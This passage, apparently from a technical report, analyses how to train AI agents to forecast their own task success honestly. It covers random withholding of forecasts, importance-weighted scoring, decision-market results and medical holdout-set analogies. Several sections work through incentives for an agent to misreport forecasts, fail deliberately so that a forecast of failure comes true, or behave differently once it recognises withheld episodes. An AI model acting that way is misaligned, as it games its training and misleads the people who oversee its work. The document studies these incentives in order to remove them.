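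A developer can measure these effects by training a second copy of the agent on success alone and comparing the two copies' success rates on easy and hard tasks separately. Giving the forecaster its own weights prevents its training from changing the agent's actions through shared weights.

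## Withholding a forecast at random when it is normally used

A manager may use an agent's forecasts to decide whether to start an attempt, add time, call a person or stop. The manager then has to see most of them, so the developer cannot hide them all. With random withholding, a random draw selects a few forecasts to hide from everyone, and the trainer grades only those.

When a forecast is withheld at random, its readers get no answer, as with the counterfactual oracle. The agent's developer must also decide what happens to the task.

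### The procedure

1. The agent gives its forecast, and a program stores it where nobody can change it.
2. The program makes a random draw, which selects the episode for withholding with probability ε.
3. In a withheld episode, nobody who could act on the forecast receives it. The task goes to a default attempt, which is the same whatever the forecast was. For example, the agent might work alone with a standard time limit.
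4. The default attempt runs to its end, the check grades the result, and the trainer scores the stored forecast against it.
5. In a shown episode, the manager reads the forecast and responds as usual. The trainer does not score the forecast, whatever the result.

The agent has to commit to its forecast before the random draw that decides whether the forecast is withheld. Otherwise, an agent that detected the outcome could forecast carefully in episodes where the forecast is withheld and report anything in the others.

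The default attempt has to be the same for every forecast. If a program hides the forecast from the manager but still uses it to set the time limit, a forecast of 1 improves the agent's chances, just as it does when the manager reads it.

Default attempts have to finish because missing results distort the grades. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and the developer abandons half of the attempts that would have failed because they look hopeless. If the trainer drops those attempts, two-thirds of the remaining ones are successes, so the forecast that earns the best grade rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

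Scoring the shown episodes too distorts the agent's best report, though trainers may want to include them because there are so many. In the manager example, the expected loss is 0.25 + (f − 0.5)² in a withheld episode and 0.3 − 0.1f in a shown one. If the trainer scores only withheld episodes, the best report is 0.5. If the trainer scores both kinds, the best report is 0.95 when the trainer withholds 10% of forecasts, and still 0.55 when the trainer withholds half.

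Leaving a forecast unscored also differs slightly from giving it a score of 0. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains one withheld episode, whose forecast scores −0.25. If the other seven count as 0, the group's average is about −0.03, so training discourages the only forecast that was scored and mildly encourages the other seven. The draw doesn't depend on the forecasts, so this adds noise but no consistent bias. A trainer can avoid the noise by making one draw for the whole group.

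### The same procedure in medicine

Doctors face a similar problem with risk scores. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Patients with high scores get aspirin, so fewer of them develop it. If statisticians refit the score to those patients, it will underestimate the risk. The paper proposes giving no score to a randomly chosen group of patients, treating them according to ordinary practice, and refitting the score to their outcomes.

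They warn that patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace this group. The same applies to episodes in which the manager saw the forecast and did nothing. A manager who leaves promising attempts alone and helps the others will mostly do nothing after high forecasts, so if only the episodes without help are graded, a forecast's chance of being graded depends on how high it is.

They also explain why a doctor might prefer a forecast of the untreated risk to a fixed point. Suppose a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, and doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. A score of 30% could then be a fixed point, because it leads to a mild treatment that leaves the risk at 30%, even though the untreated risk of 50% would have justified a stronger one. A manager deciding whether to send help likewise needs to know the agent's chance of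 success without it, and episodes where the forecast is withheld measure that chance.

Withholding a forecast can harm the people who go without it. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that withholding must not expose patients to unacceptable risk, but also that a holdout group may be the only workable way to update a score when nobody recorded which treatments the score led to. A developer could exempt tasks from withholding when a failure without the forecast would do serious damage, such as changes to a live customer database. But an agent that recognises the exempt tasks has no incentive to forecast accurately on them, and the manager may need good forecasts most on those tasks.

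In software, unlike in medicine, the developer can sometimes copy the task, let the manager act on the forecast with the original, and run the default attempt on the copy. This requires an extra attempt, and it works only if the copy behaves like the original and the attempt on the copy is made without access to the forecast.

### How selective grading rewards a lie

Suppose a manager sends a task to a person whenever the agent's forecast is below 0.3. The agent never attempts those tasks, so the trainer has no result to grade and records a score of 0. An agent with a 50% chance of success then has an expected score of −0.25 if it reports 0.5, but scores 0 if it reports 0.2.

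An agent that is unsure of the result always scores better by giving the task away, since no graded forecast can score above 0.

The trainer cannot fix this by choosing a different score for ungraded tasks. Suppose that score is −0.21, the expected score for an honest, graded forecast when the agent has a 30% chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance expects −0.25 from an honest forecast, so it still does better by reporting 0.2 and receiving −0.21. An agent with a 10% chance now does better by reporting 0.3, because its attempt then goes ahead and it expects −0.13 instead of −0.21. Raising the score for ungraded tasks strengthens the incentive to report too low a chance, and lowering it strengthens the incentive to report too high a chance.

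Economists found the same problem in decision markets, where forecasters predict what would happen under each available action and a decision maker uses the predictions to choose an action. Robin Hanson, who proposed these markets, suggested cancelling the bets on every action not taken.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which an expert gains by lying because only the forecast for the chosen option is rewarded. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the market's wind forecast needed no correction. If the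 expert also claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert earns a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can guarantee a strict incentive for honesty about every action only if every action has a positive probability of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an action that the company will never take, any given report earns them both the same expected score, so the same report is best for both. That report cannot be honest for both, because their beliefs differ.

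The decision maker has to give each action at least a small chance of being taken and also divide each score by the probability of the action that produced it. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions the assistant rarely grades unless those questions count for proportionally more when they are graded.

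In the handover example, suppose the attempt now goes ahead with probability 0.9 after a forecast of 0.3 or higher, and with probability 0.1 after a lower one. If π(f) is the probability of an attempt after a forecast of f, the weighted score is

−(f − Y)² / π(f)

when the attempt happens and 0 when it does not. The attempt happens with probability π(f), which cancels the division, so the agent expects the ordinary Brier score whatever π(f) is. An agent with a 50% chance then expects −0.25 from an honest report and −0.34 from a report of 0.2.

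| How the trainer grades | Expected score for reporting 0.5 | Expected score for reporting 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt certain at 0.3 or above, impossible below | −0.25 | 0 |
| Attempt probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, no weighting | −0.225 | −0.034 |
| Attempt probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, weighted | −0.25 | −0.34 |
| Random withholding in 10% of episodes, no weighting | −0.025 | −0.034 |

An agent can still improve its unweighted score by lying, because a low forecast usually avoids a grade. Random withholding doesn't have this problem, since every forecast has the same 10% chance of being graded. A developer can withhold some forecasts more often than others, but must then divide each score by the probability of withholding that forecast.

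Weighting increases the penalty for an inaccurate forecast when an attempt is unlikely. With an attempt probability of 0.1, a success after a forecast of 0.2 scores −6.4 instead of −0.64. Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the decision maker's possible loss has no limit if the probability of an action can approach zero. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) point out in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that the decision maker also has to take some actions it would reject based on the forecasts.

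The weighted version grades most attempts that follow high forecasts, so it yields far more data than withholding 10% of forecasts. But it works only if the forecast affects nothing except whether the attempt happens. If the manager also gives more time after a forecast of 0.9 than after one of 0.4, the agent can again improve its score by using its forecast to change its chances of success, and the weights don't correct for that.

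A developer could handle this by treating each response as a separate action. The agent would separately forecast its chance of success if it works alone, if it gets double the time, and if a person helps. The manager would choose each response at least occasionally. The manager would then learn how much each kind of help improves the chance of success, but there would be fewer graded episodes for each kind of forecast.

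Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) write in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that forecasters do not need to know the exact probability of each action, as long as they trust that every action is possible. This trust may not be enough for an agent in training, because it learns from the scores it receives. If low forecasts never lead to an attempt during training, the agent learns nothing from the possibility of one.

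### Exceptions and outside interests

The requirements are slightly weaker for a single forecaster, such as an agent predicting its own success. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, worked out which scores keep a single forecaster honest under any decision rule, including rules with no randomness. In the handover example, one such score gives 0 to every forecast below 0.3. For a higher forecast, the score is the Brier loss of a constant forecast of 0.3 minus the Brier loss of the agent's forecast.

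An agent with a 50% chance of success expects a score of 0.04 if it reports honestly, so it no longer gains by reporting 0.2. An agent with a 10% chance expects −0.05 if it reports 0.4 and 0 if it hands over the task. Both therefore choose correctly whether to hand over the task, without any random draw. But every forecast below 0.3 gets the same score, so the agent has no reason to distinguish a 5% chance from a 25% chance. This may be good enough for a developer who only needs to know whether to hand over the task.

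All of these results assume that the forecaster cares only about its score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers forecasters who also care which decision is made. In his example, a mayor will move a ceremony indoors if rain is likely, and the weather forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall. The mayor can restore honesty by adding a payment that offsets the forecaster's interest in each decision, but must know the size of that interest.

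An agent has an interest in the manager's decision largely because it is rewarded for success, and a trainer can mask that reward from the forecast's tokens. The mask might not remove a preference the agent acquired in earlier training, such as a preference for finishing tasks itself. The trainer would not know how strong that preference was, so the mayor's solution would be hard to apply.

### What withholding does to deliberate failure

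Withholding a forecast prevents readers from changing the result, but the agent can still change it by failing on purpose. *Joint Scoring Rules*, a 2024 paper on predictions that influence decisions, warns that training a model on its prediction scores could teach it to choose actions because they are easy to predict. Excluding the forecast's score from the training signal for the agent's actions removes that incentive. Otherwise, the strength of the incentive depends on how the trainer weights the scores of withheld forecasts.

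Suppose the trainer pays w for every success and subtracts λ times the Brier loss in withheld episodes only. For simplicity, suppose also that the agent's chance of success is p in both kinds of episode. If the agent cannot tell them apart, trying its best and forecasting honestly gives an expected reward of

wp − ελp(1 − p).

This is the earlier formula with ελ in place of λ. With w = 1 and λ = 4, an agent graded in every episode scores higher by failing on purpose whenever its chance of success is below 75%. If the trainer withholds 10% of forecasts, the effective weight ελ is 0.4, and failing on purpose never raises the agent's score.

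The protection comes entirely from giving the forecast's score less weight. The expected penalty for misjudging p also shrinks, from λ(f − p)² to ελ(f − p)². A trainer could get the same incentives by hiding every forecast and grading it with λ = 0.4.

To restore the full incentive for accuracy, the trainer can divide each score from a withheld forecast by ε, which is a form of importance weighting. Each score then counts ten times as much but occurs a tenth as often, so the average weight is λ again. This also restores the agent's incentive to fail deliberately when its chance of success is below 75%.

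An agent whose acting process can identify withheld episodes can do better by forecasting failure every time, failing deliberately in the withheld episodes, and trying its best in the others. The low average weight no longer prevents deliberate failure, because the agent compares success and failure within a withheld episode, where the full penalty applies. The table uses w = 1, λ = 4 and ε = 0.1.

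| Grading | Can the acting process identify withheld episodes? | Weight on the Brier loss that affects its choice | Failing pays when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode | Does not apply | 4 | 75% |
| Withheld episodes, no weighting | No | 0.4 | Never |
| Withheld episodes, importance weighting | No | 4 | 75% |
| Withheld episodes, no weighting | Yes | 4 | 75%, in withheld episodes only |
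| Withheld episodes, importance weighting | Yes | 40 | 97.5%, in withheld episodes only |

Importance weighting can make even the equal weighting unsafe. With w = λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the forecast score has a weight of 10 in a withheld episode. An agent that recognises such an episode then does better by failing on purpose whenever its chance of success is below 90%. To prevent this, λ must be at most εw.

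The resulting grades would look excellent because every withheld forecast of failure would come true, but the manager would read the same forecast for tasks that the agent goes on to complete. If the forecast gets credit for success in shown episodes, the agent's gain also depends on how the manager responds. Forecasting failure makes the agent succeed less often if the manager cuts the time for unpromising attempts. If the manager sends help instead, the agent may succeed more often.

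A trainer who uses random withholding should therefore keep the mask on the actions, particularly with importance weighting.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a different mask, for training that deliberately lets a forecast's accuracy affect the agent. The forecast is of the agent's risk on new tasks and is based on its measured risk on earlier ones, so it is not a self-forecast. Training could make the forecast more accurate by making the agent riskier. The mask prevents this by allowing only changes that would lower the risk score. Because shared weights can still let the risk rise, the paper reports the measured risk in every experiment.

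### The state of the evidence

No published experiment appears to have tested random withholding on an agent's forecasts of its own success. The case for it rests on the mathematics and on experiments in other settings.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) ran the closest test of the decision-market result in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*. They simulated a decision maker who chooses between two urns and wants one of the red type. Several simple learning programs received private clues about the urns and reported, one after another, the probability that each was red. The decision maker used the last report to choose an urn, and each program's score depended on how much it had improved the previous report.

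The programs quickly learned to report accurately when the decision maker chose at random, every urn had some chance of being chosen, and scores were divided by the probability of the choice. Together they learned as efficiently as a single program that had all the clues. When the decision maker always chose the urn that looked best, some of the programs' reports became manipulative, although the decisions were often still surprisingly good. A developer who checked only the quality of the decisions might miss the manipulative reports.

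The simulation supports combining random choice with weighted scores, but it leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that an agent can influence whether its attempt succeeds as well as whether it goes ahead. In the simulation, each urn's type was fixed before anyone reported, so the programs could influence which urn the decision maker opened but not what was inside.

*Joint Scoring Rules* compares two training methods. One scores two predictions from the same model against each other, and the other trains the model in an environment where its predictions cannot affect outcomes, which is the condition that withheld episodes create. The first method reduced the influence of self-fulfilling incentives on the predictions faster and further. Withholding may therefore be a slow way to correct a model that has already learned to exploit its influence on outcomes, even if it gives the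 right incentive. The comparison did not involve an agent forecasting its own success.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, covers part of this design. Models read the logs of their own finished runs and forecast their scores on hidden tests. On average, every model overestimated its score, by amounts ranging from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 points for Gemini 4 Argon. The forecasts came too late to affect the runs, so they measure overconfidence cleanly, but they cannot show how an agent forecasts when a manager will respond to the forecast.

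*ANTE* (2026) trains coding agents to predict the results of their steps before carrying them out. Its scoring rule rewards correct predictions that the agent chose to trust, including predictions that a check would fail. In one training run, a 32-billion-parameter model earned this reward for correctly predicting a failing check. This isn't evidence that the model failed deliberately, since programmers often run a check to confirm that a bug exists. It does show that developers already reward agents for predicting their own failures when the same agent then takes the step.

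A direct test would need two copies of the same agent and a manager or program that responds to their forecasts. One copy would train on scores from every episode and the other only on scores from episodes where the forecast was withheld, with the same number of graded forecasts for each. Comparing both copies' forecasts with their results in new withheld episodes would show whether withholding removes the exaggeration the theory predicts. Comparing their success rates in withheld and shown episodes, with the manager's response held constant, would show whether either copy had learned to fail when its forecast counted.

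## The data lost and the bias removed, in numbers

A developer who withholds 5% of forecasts can grade only one episode in twenty. The other nineteen also have results, but the manager's response to the forecast has shifted them. Whether those results are worth discarding depends on the size of the shift and the number of episodes.

### A few clean results or many shifted ones

Suppose the developer wants to know how often an agent succeeds at a group of similar tasks when nobody reads its forecast. A forecast that differs from this rate has a higher expected Brier loss, by the square of the difference, so squared error is the natural way to compare two estimates of the rate.

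Averaging the results of about N shown episodes gives an expected squared error of

δ² + v/N.

Here δ is the bias, meaning the amount by which the forecast's readers change the success rate, and v is the variance of a single result. The variance equals p(1 − p), or 0.25 for an agent that succeeds half the time. If the developer averages only the withheld episodes, the expected squared error is

v/(εN).

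Collecting more episodes shrinks both variance terms but leaves δ² unchanged.

In the manager example, the agent succeeds 50% of the time on its own and 60% of the time when the manager reads the fixed-point forecast of 0.6, so δ is 0.1. The two estimates are about equally accurate once the developer has 0.25/0.1² = 25 withheld results, which takes 500 episodes at a withholding rate of 5%. If the manager changed the success rate by only 2 percentage points, the developer would need 625 withheld results, or 12,500 episodes.

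The table gives the typical error of each estimate (the square root of the expected squared error) in percentage points.

| Total episodes | Withheld at 5% | Error using withheld episodes | Error using shown episodes, δ = 0.1 | Error using shown episodes, δ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 22.4 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| 500 | 25 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| 12,500 | 625 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
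| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.7 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Medical statisticians face the same choice when they have a small randomised trial and a large set of ordinary patient records. *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (Chen, Zhang and Ye, 2021) proves that it is near-optimal to use the trial alone if the bias in the records could exceed the trial's standard error, and to pool the two otherwise. The standard error of 25 withheld results is 0.5/√25 = 0.1, so the paper's threshold agrees with the calculation above.

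The developer usually doesn't know δ and has to estimate it by comparing withheld results with shown ones. It takes about 100 withheld results for a difference of 10 points to reach two standard errors, and about 2,500 for a difference of 2 points. The withheld results therefore start to give the better estimate well before the developer can be confident that they do.

These counts also assume that the bias stays the same, which is reasonable if the developer only wants to measure success rates or rescale forecasts. But in the manager example, an agent trained on Brier scores from shown episodes does best by reporting 1. That report misses the unassisted chance by 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25, which is the same squared error as using a single withheld result as the whole estimate.

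### How importance weights add noise

Dividing each withheld score by ε adds noise but no information. Suppose an agent with a 50% chance of success reports 0.5 every time. Its Brier loss is 0.25 whether it succeeds or fails, so the average over any number of withheld episodes is 0.25. With ε = 5%, the weighted loss is 5 in each withheld episode and 0 in every other episode. The expected number of withheld episodes in 1,000 is 50, but the weighted average over all 1,000 is 0.30 if the draw selects 60 and 0.20 if it selects 40.

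In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) calculated how much weighting increases variance for systems that learn an action's reward only when they take it. If the chance of observing a reward is ε, weighting adds (1 − ε)/ε times the square of the expected reward to the variance of each term. The factor (1 − ε)/ε is 1 at a withholding rate of 50%, 9 at 10%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. Weighting also multiplies the variance from luck in the results by 1/ε.

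A developer who only needs an average can avoid the extra noise by dividing the total by the actual number of withheld episodes. This is harder in training because the algorithm updates the model after each batch. With batches of 64 episodes and a withholding rate of 1%, about half the batches contain no withheld episode, and in the rest a single forecast may count a hundred times. The trainer can save withheld forecasts from several batches and update on them together, but some will then come from a slightly older version of the agent.

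### The cost of going without a forecast

A withheld episode also costs the developer whatever the manager could have saved by reading the forecast. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues included this cost when they asked how many patients should go without a medical risk score so that statisticians can update it safely. If n patients out of N go without the score, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

The average cost is k₁ for a patient without a score and k₂(n) for a patient with one. k₂ depends on n because statisticians fit the score to the n patients without one. For an agent, k₁ is the average cost of a task when the manager sees no forecast, and k₂(n) is the average when the manager sees a forecast trained on n withheld episodes.

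They proved that this total has a single lowest point under four assumptions:

- The cost of a patient without a score does not depend on how many others go without.
- Fitting the score to more patients always makes it more useful.
- A score fitted to very few patients is worse than none, and one fitted to enough patients is better than none.
- Each additional patient improves the score by less than the one before.

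Adding a patient to a small holdout group noticeably improves the score for everyone else. The improvement shrinks as the group grows, but the harm from leaving each additional patient without a score stays the same. At some group size, the benefit of adding one more patient balances that harm.

They also compared strategies over many updates, for a population whose true risks drift over time. With a holdout group, the total cost can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the population size. With naive updating, which refits the score to patients whose treatment it has already influenced, the cost grows at least in proportion to N, because more data cannot remove the bias. If the population becomes 1,000 times larger, the first cost can grow by a factor of only about 100, while the second grows by at least 1,000. Achieving the slower growth requires ten times as many patients in each holdout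 group and ten times as many updates.

These growth rates also require that the true risks change gradually, that the score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, and that the loss from using an imperfect score is proportional to that error. If the error stops falling before it reaches zero, the loss under the holdout strategy also grows in proportion to N. This could easily happen with an agent that never learns to recognise some of the tasks it will fail. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues expect a holdout group to remain better than naive updating in that case, but their theorems do not cover it.

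They applied the method to the pre-eclampsia score mentioned earlier, in a population of 5 million with about 80,000 pregnancies a year. Refitting the score every five years gives N ≈ 400,000. They assumed that doctors would give aspirin to the 10% of patients with the highest scores, and measured harm by the number of pre-eclampsia cases.

The recommended holdout group was 10,271 patients, or 2.6% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method, which makes weaker assumptions about how the score improves with more data, gave 13,313. The expected number of cases over five years was almost the same for both sizes, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. The example is only an illustration, because the original patient data was unavailable and the estimate of how the score would improve came from synthetic data.

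### The best withholding rate

If the cost of an imperfect forecast falls in proportion to 1/n, the best number of withheld episodes has a simple formula. Let

k₂(n) = c + b/n,

where c is the average cost of a task with a perfect forecast and b measures how much it costs to have limited data. The total cost is then

k₁n + (c + b/n)(N − n) = (k₁ − c)n + bN/n + cN − b.

The first term rises with n and the second falls. Setting the slope, k₁ − c − bN/n², to zero gives

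n* = √(bN/(k₁ − c)).

Suppose a coding service expects 10,000 tasks before it next refits its forecasts. Poor decisions about time and staff cost $3 per task when the manager has no forecast and $1 when the manager has a perfect one. The service sorts its tasks into 20 equal groups and uses the n withheld results to estimate a success rate for each group, so each estimate has a squared error of 0.25/(n/20) = 5/n. Each unit of squared error costs $40 per task, so a forecast that is wrong by 10 percentage points costs $0.40 per task, and b is 40 × 5 = 200.

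The best number of withheld episodes is √(200 × 10,000/2) = 1,000, a withholding rate of 10%. Withholding forecasts on those tasks costs $2,000. Errors in the forecasts cost $0.20 on each of the other 9,000 tasks, or $1,800. Together, these add $3,800 to what the tasks would have cost with perfect forecasts.

Withholding 500 too few episodes would add $1,000 to that total, while withholding 500 too many would add about $333. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues likewise advise erring on the side of too large a holdout group.

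The service could instead show every forecast and estimate the success rates from shown episodes. The table compares the extra loss from the two approaches, assuming the forecasts' influence stays fixed.

| Tasks | Best number to withhold | Extra cost with withholding | Extra cost using shown results, δ = 0.1 | Extra cost using shown results, δ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 316 (32%) | $1,100 | $600 | $200 |
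| 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | $3,800 | $4,200 | $400 |
| 100,000 | 3,162 (3.2%) | $12,400 | $40,200 | $1,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 (1%) | $39,800 | $400,200 | $16,200 |
| 10,000,000 | 31,623 (0.3%) | $126,300 | $4,000,200 | $160,200 |

Withholding forecasts becomes the better choice at about 7,900 tasks if the manager's response changes the success rate by 10 percentage points, but only at about 6.2 million if it changes the rate by 2 points. For the 2-point change, 250,000 tasks would be enough if only accuracy mattered: 12,500 for each of the 20 groups, with forecasts withheld on 5% of them. Most of the difference between 250,000 and 6.2 million comes from what is lost when managers work without forecasts. A service whose managers barely respond to forecasts may therefore do better to accept a small bias.

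To use the formula, a developer needs to know b. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest estimating it by fitting scores to samples of different sizes from existing holdout data, measuring how the error falls as the samples grow, and converting error into cost with a few direct measurements or expert estimates. A developer can do the same with withheld episodes from an earlier period.

### Long tasks and changing agents

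Hidden forecasts avoid these costs because every episode is graded. When managers use the forecasts, longer tasks make each withheld episode more expensive, but that does not always mean the developer should withhold fewer. If every cost in the coding example were ten times as high, b and k₁ − c would both grow tenfold, and the best number to withhold would still be 1,000, because bad forecasts would also cost more and better data would be worth more.

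Two other features of long tasks do change the answer. A developer usually runs fewer of them, and with only 400 tasks the formula gives 200 withheld episodes, half of the total. A withheld attempt also has to run to the end, so the developer pays for hopeless attempts that a manager would have stopped early. This raises k₁ without raising b. If k₁ − c rose from $2 to $8, the best number of episodes to withhold out of 10,000 would fall from 1,000 to 500.

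Old grades also become less useful as the agent improves. Suppose the agent's success rate rises by g each week, and the developer averages m withheld results a week over the last T weeks. The average result is T/2 weeks old, so the estimate falls behind by gT/2, and its expected squared error is

(gT/2)² + v/(mT).

The typical error is lowest when the window, T, is the cube root of 2v/(mg²). If the agent improves by 1 percentage point a week and the developer collects 25 withheld results a week, the best window is just under 6 weeks, with a typical error of 5.1 points. With 200 results a week, the best window is about 3 weeks and the error is 2.5 points.

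Replacing the agent with a new model can make all the old results misleading at once. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that a fresh holdout group can be used to reset the score after a sudden change. A developer could similarly withhold more forecasts just after introducing a new model, and fewer once its success rates are known.

### Splitting attempts at the same task

A developer who runs several attempts at each task can ask for one forecast per task, show it in most of the attempts and withhold it in the rest. Withholding it in one of every eight attempts gives a withholding rate of 12.5%, and every task then has results both with and without the forecast shown.

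Attempting each task twice, once with the forecast withheld and once with it shown, makes it easier to measure how much the forecast's readers change the outcome. Suppose half the tasks have an 80% chance of success when the forecast is withheld and half have a 20% chance, and that showing it adds 10 percentage points to each. If the developer compares a withheld attempt at one task with a shown attempt at another, the difference between the two results has a variance of 0.49, partly because one task may be much easier than the other. If both attempts are at the same task, the variance is 0.31, so the developer needs about 37% fewer pairs for the same precision.

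The developer should spread the withheld attempts over many tasks, because several attempts at one task give less information about the other tasks. Splitting a group of attempts works only where the developer can copy the task. It is more useful for measuring influence or rescaling forecasts, but a single draw for the whole group may still be better for training the forecast, for the reason given earlier.

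### Using shown episodes without inheriting their bias

Shown episodes still contain information about which tasks are hard, even if their success rates are too high. Doubly robust estimation uses that information and corrects the bias with the withheld results. It works as follows:

1. The developer trains a model on earlier episodes to predict success from the task. Call its prediction r.
2. The developer averages r over all the new episodes, both shown and withheld.
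3. In each withheld episode, the developer subtracts r from the result, Y, and divides the difference by ε.
4. The developer adds up these corrections, divides the total by N, and adds it to the average from step 2.

The estimate is therefore the average over all N episodes of

r + I(Y − r)/ε,

where I is 1 in a withheld episode and 0 in a shown one. Dudík and colleagues proved that this estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the observation probabilities are correct, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust. A developer who runs the random draw knows ε exactly, so the estimate has no bias even when every prediction is wrong.

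Suppose 50 of 1,000 episodes are withheld, using the earlier tasks with 80% and 20% chances of success. Averaging the withheld results gives a typical error of 7.1 points. If the model predicts the unassisted chance of every task perfectly, the doubly robust estimate has a typical error of 5.7 points, about what averaging 76 withheld results would give. If the model has learned from shown episodes and overestimates every chance by 10 points, the error rises only to 5.9 points.

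The improvement is limited because the model cannot predict luck. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) shows that the noise in the results, divided by the observation probability, remains even with a perfect model. If the tasks instead had success chances of 98% and 2%, luck would affect few results, and the same 50 withheld results would be worth about 400.

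Doubly robust estimation was tested on nine public classification datasets, with all but one randomly chosen piece of feedback hidden for each example. Estimates from the model's predictions alone were heavily biased. Importance weighting and doubly robust estimation were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimates varied less. Classifiers trained with doubly robust estimates also made fewer errors than those trained with importance weighting.

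The method has three requirements that matter here. Every task must have some chance of being withheld, because the estimate for a task that is never withheld depends entirely on the model. The developer must fit the model to episodes other than those it helps evaluate. Nothing may have influenced the withheld results, because the estimate treats them as correct.

A trainer could use the same idea to score every forecast. In each episode, the forecast f receives a loss of

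(f − r)² + r(1 − r),

which is the expected Brier loss if r is the true chance of success. In a withheld episode, the trainer adds (1 − 2f)(Y − r)/ε. On average the total equals the ordinary Brier loss for the unassisted attempt, whatever the value of r.

Suppose r is 0.6 because the model learned from shown episodes, but the unassisted chance is 0.5. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24 before the correction and 0.26 after it. A forecast of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25 both before and after, so the correction makes the honest forecast the best choice again. The results of shown episodes never enter the score directly, so the agent cannot improve its score by influencing the manager. The experiments by Dudík and colleagues did not involve forecasts, so only the algebra supports this use.

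### How much to trust the predictions

Prediction-powered inference, a closely related method, combines a few trusted results with many easily obtained predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the developer can multiply the predictions by a weight between 0 and 1, and that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. A weight of 0 removes the predictions from the estimate. *PPI++* (2023) chooses the weight from the data, and in its simulations the method fell back on the trusted results when the predictions were very noisy.

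With a well-chosen weight and unlimited predictions, n withheld results give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) results would alone, where ρ is the correlation between the predictions and the results. At a correlation of 0.6, 50 results are equivalent to about 78, but at 0.2 they are equivalent to only 52. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that the estimate relies heavily on the small trusted sample even with unlimited predictions.

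Good predictions can also help a developer decide which forecasts to withhold. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out how often to buy an expensive grade when a cheap one is available for every case. Up to a limit, the best rate for each case is proportional to the typical error of its cheap grade. If the cheap grade is an accurate prediction of the agent's chance of success, the developer should withhold the forecast about 2.3 times as often on a task with a 50% chance as on one with a 95% chance. The developer should then divide each correction by that task's withholding rate.

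A prediction made from the task description can serve as the cheap grade, but a shown result usually cannot, because a task attempted only once has either a shown result or a withheld one, not both. Even when the developer runs both kinds of attempt, a single shown result predicts the withheld one poorly. On the tasks with 80% and 20% chances of success, the average squared difference between the two results is 0.32, larger than the 0.25 from guessing 50% every time. Averaging seven shown attempts lowers the figure to 0.19, which is good enough to help.

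### Accepting some bias

Other methods mix the two averages directly and accept some bias to reduce noise. Chen, Zhang and Ye propose one that does not require the developer to know δ. It measures the difference between the two averages, treats a margin of a few standard errors as noise, and corrects the shown average only for the part beyond that margin. They prove that its error is close to the best possible, apart from a factor that grows slowly with the amount of data.

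That factor can matter with realistic numbers. Suppose the agent succeeds in 50% of 100 withheld episodes and 60% of 1,900 shown ones. The standard error of the difference is 5.1 points, so the 10-point gap is within a margin of two standard errors, and the method pools the data and reports about 59.5%. If the true unassisted rate is 50%, that estimate is off by 9.5 points, nearly twice the 5-point standard error of the withheld results alone. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) reports a similar trade-off, in which the settings that gain most when there is no bias can do substantially worse when there is a lot.

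A developer with many groups of tasks can use all of them to judge how far to trust the shown results. *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2020) describes a way to move a set of unbiased estimates part of the way towards the biased ones, and gives checkable conditions under which this lowers the overall error. The estimates for some groups may still get worse.

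None of these mixtures lets a developer claim much more certainty. Chen, Zhang and Ye proved that a confidence interval generally cannot be much narrower than one based on the trial alone unless there is good reason beforehand to believe the bias is small. With 100 withheld results, a 95% interval for a success rate near one half extends about 10 percentage points either side, and adding a million shown episodes does not safely narrow it.

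### Learning the effect of the forecast from shown episodes

Episodes in which the manager sees the forecast can also reveal how the manager responds to it, but only if forecasts vary among otherwise similar tasks. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proved that if a task's features completely determine the forecast, the data are generally not enough to separate the forecast's effect from that of the features. If an agent always forecasts 0.2 on one kind of task and usually fails, the tasks may be hard, or the manager may be allowing less time for them because of the low forecast.

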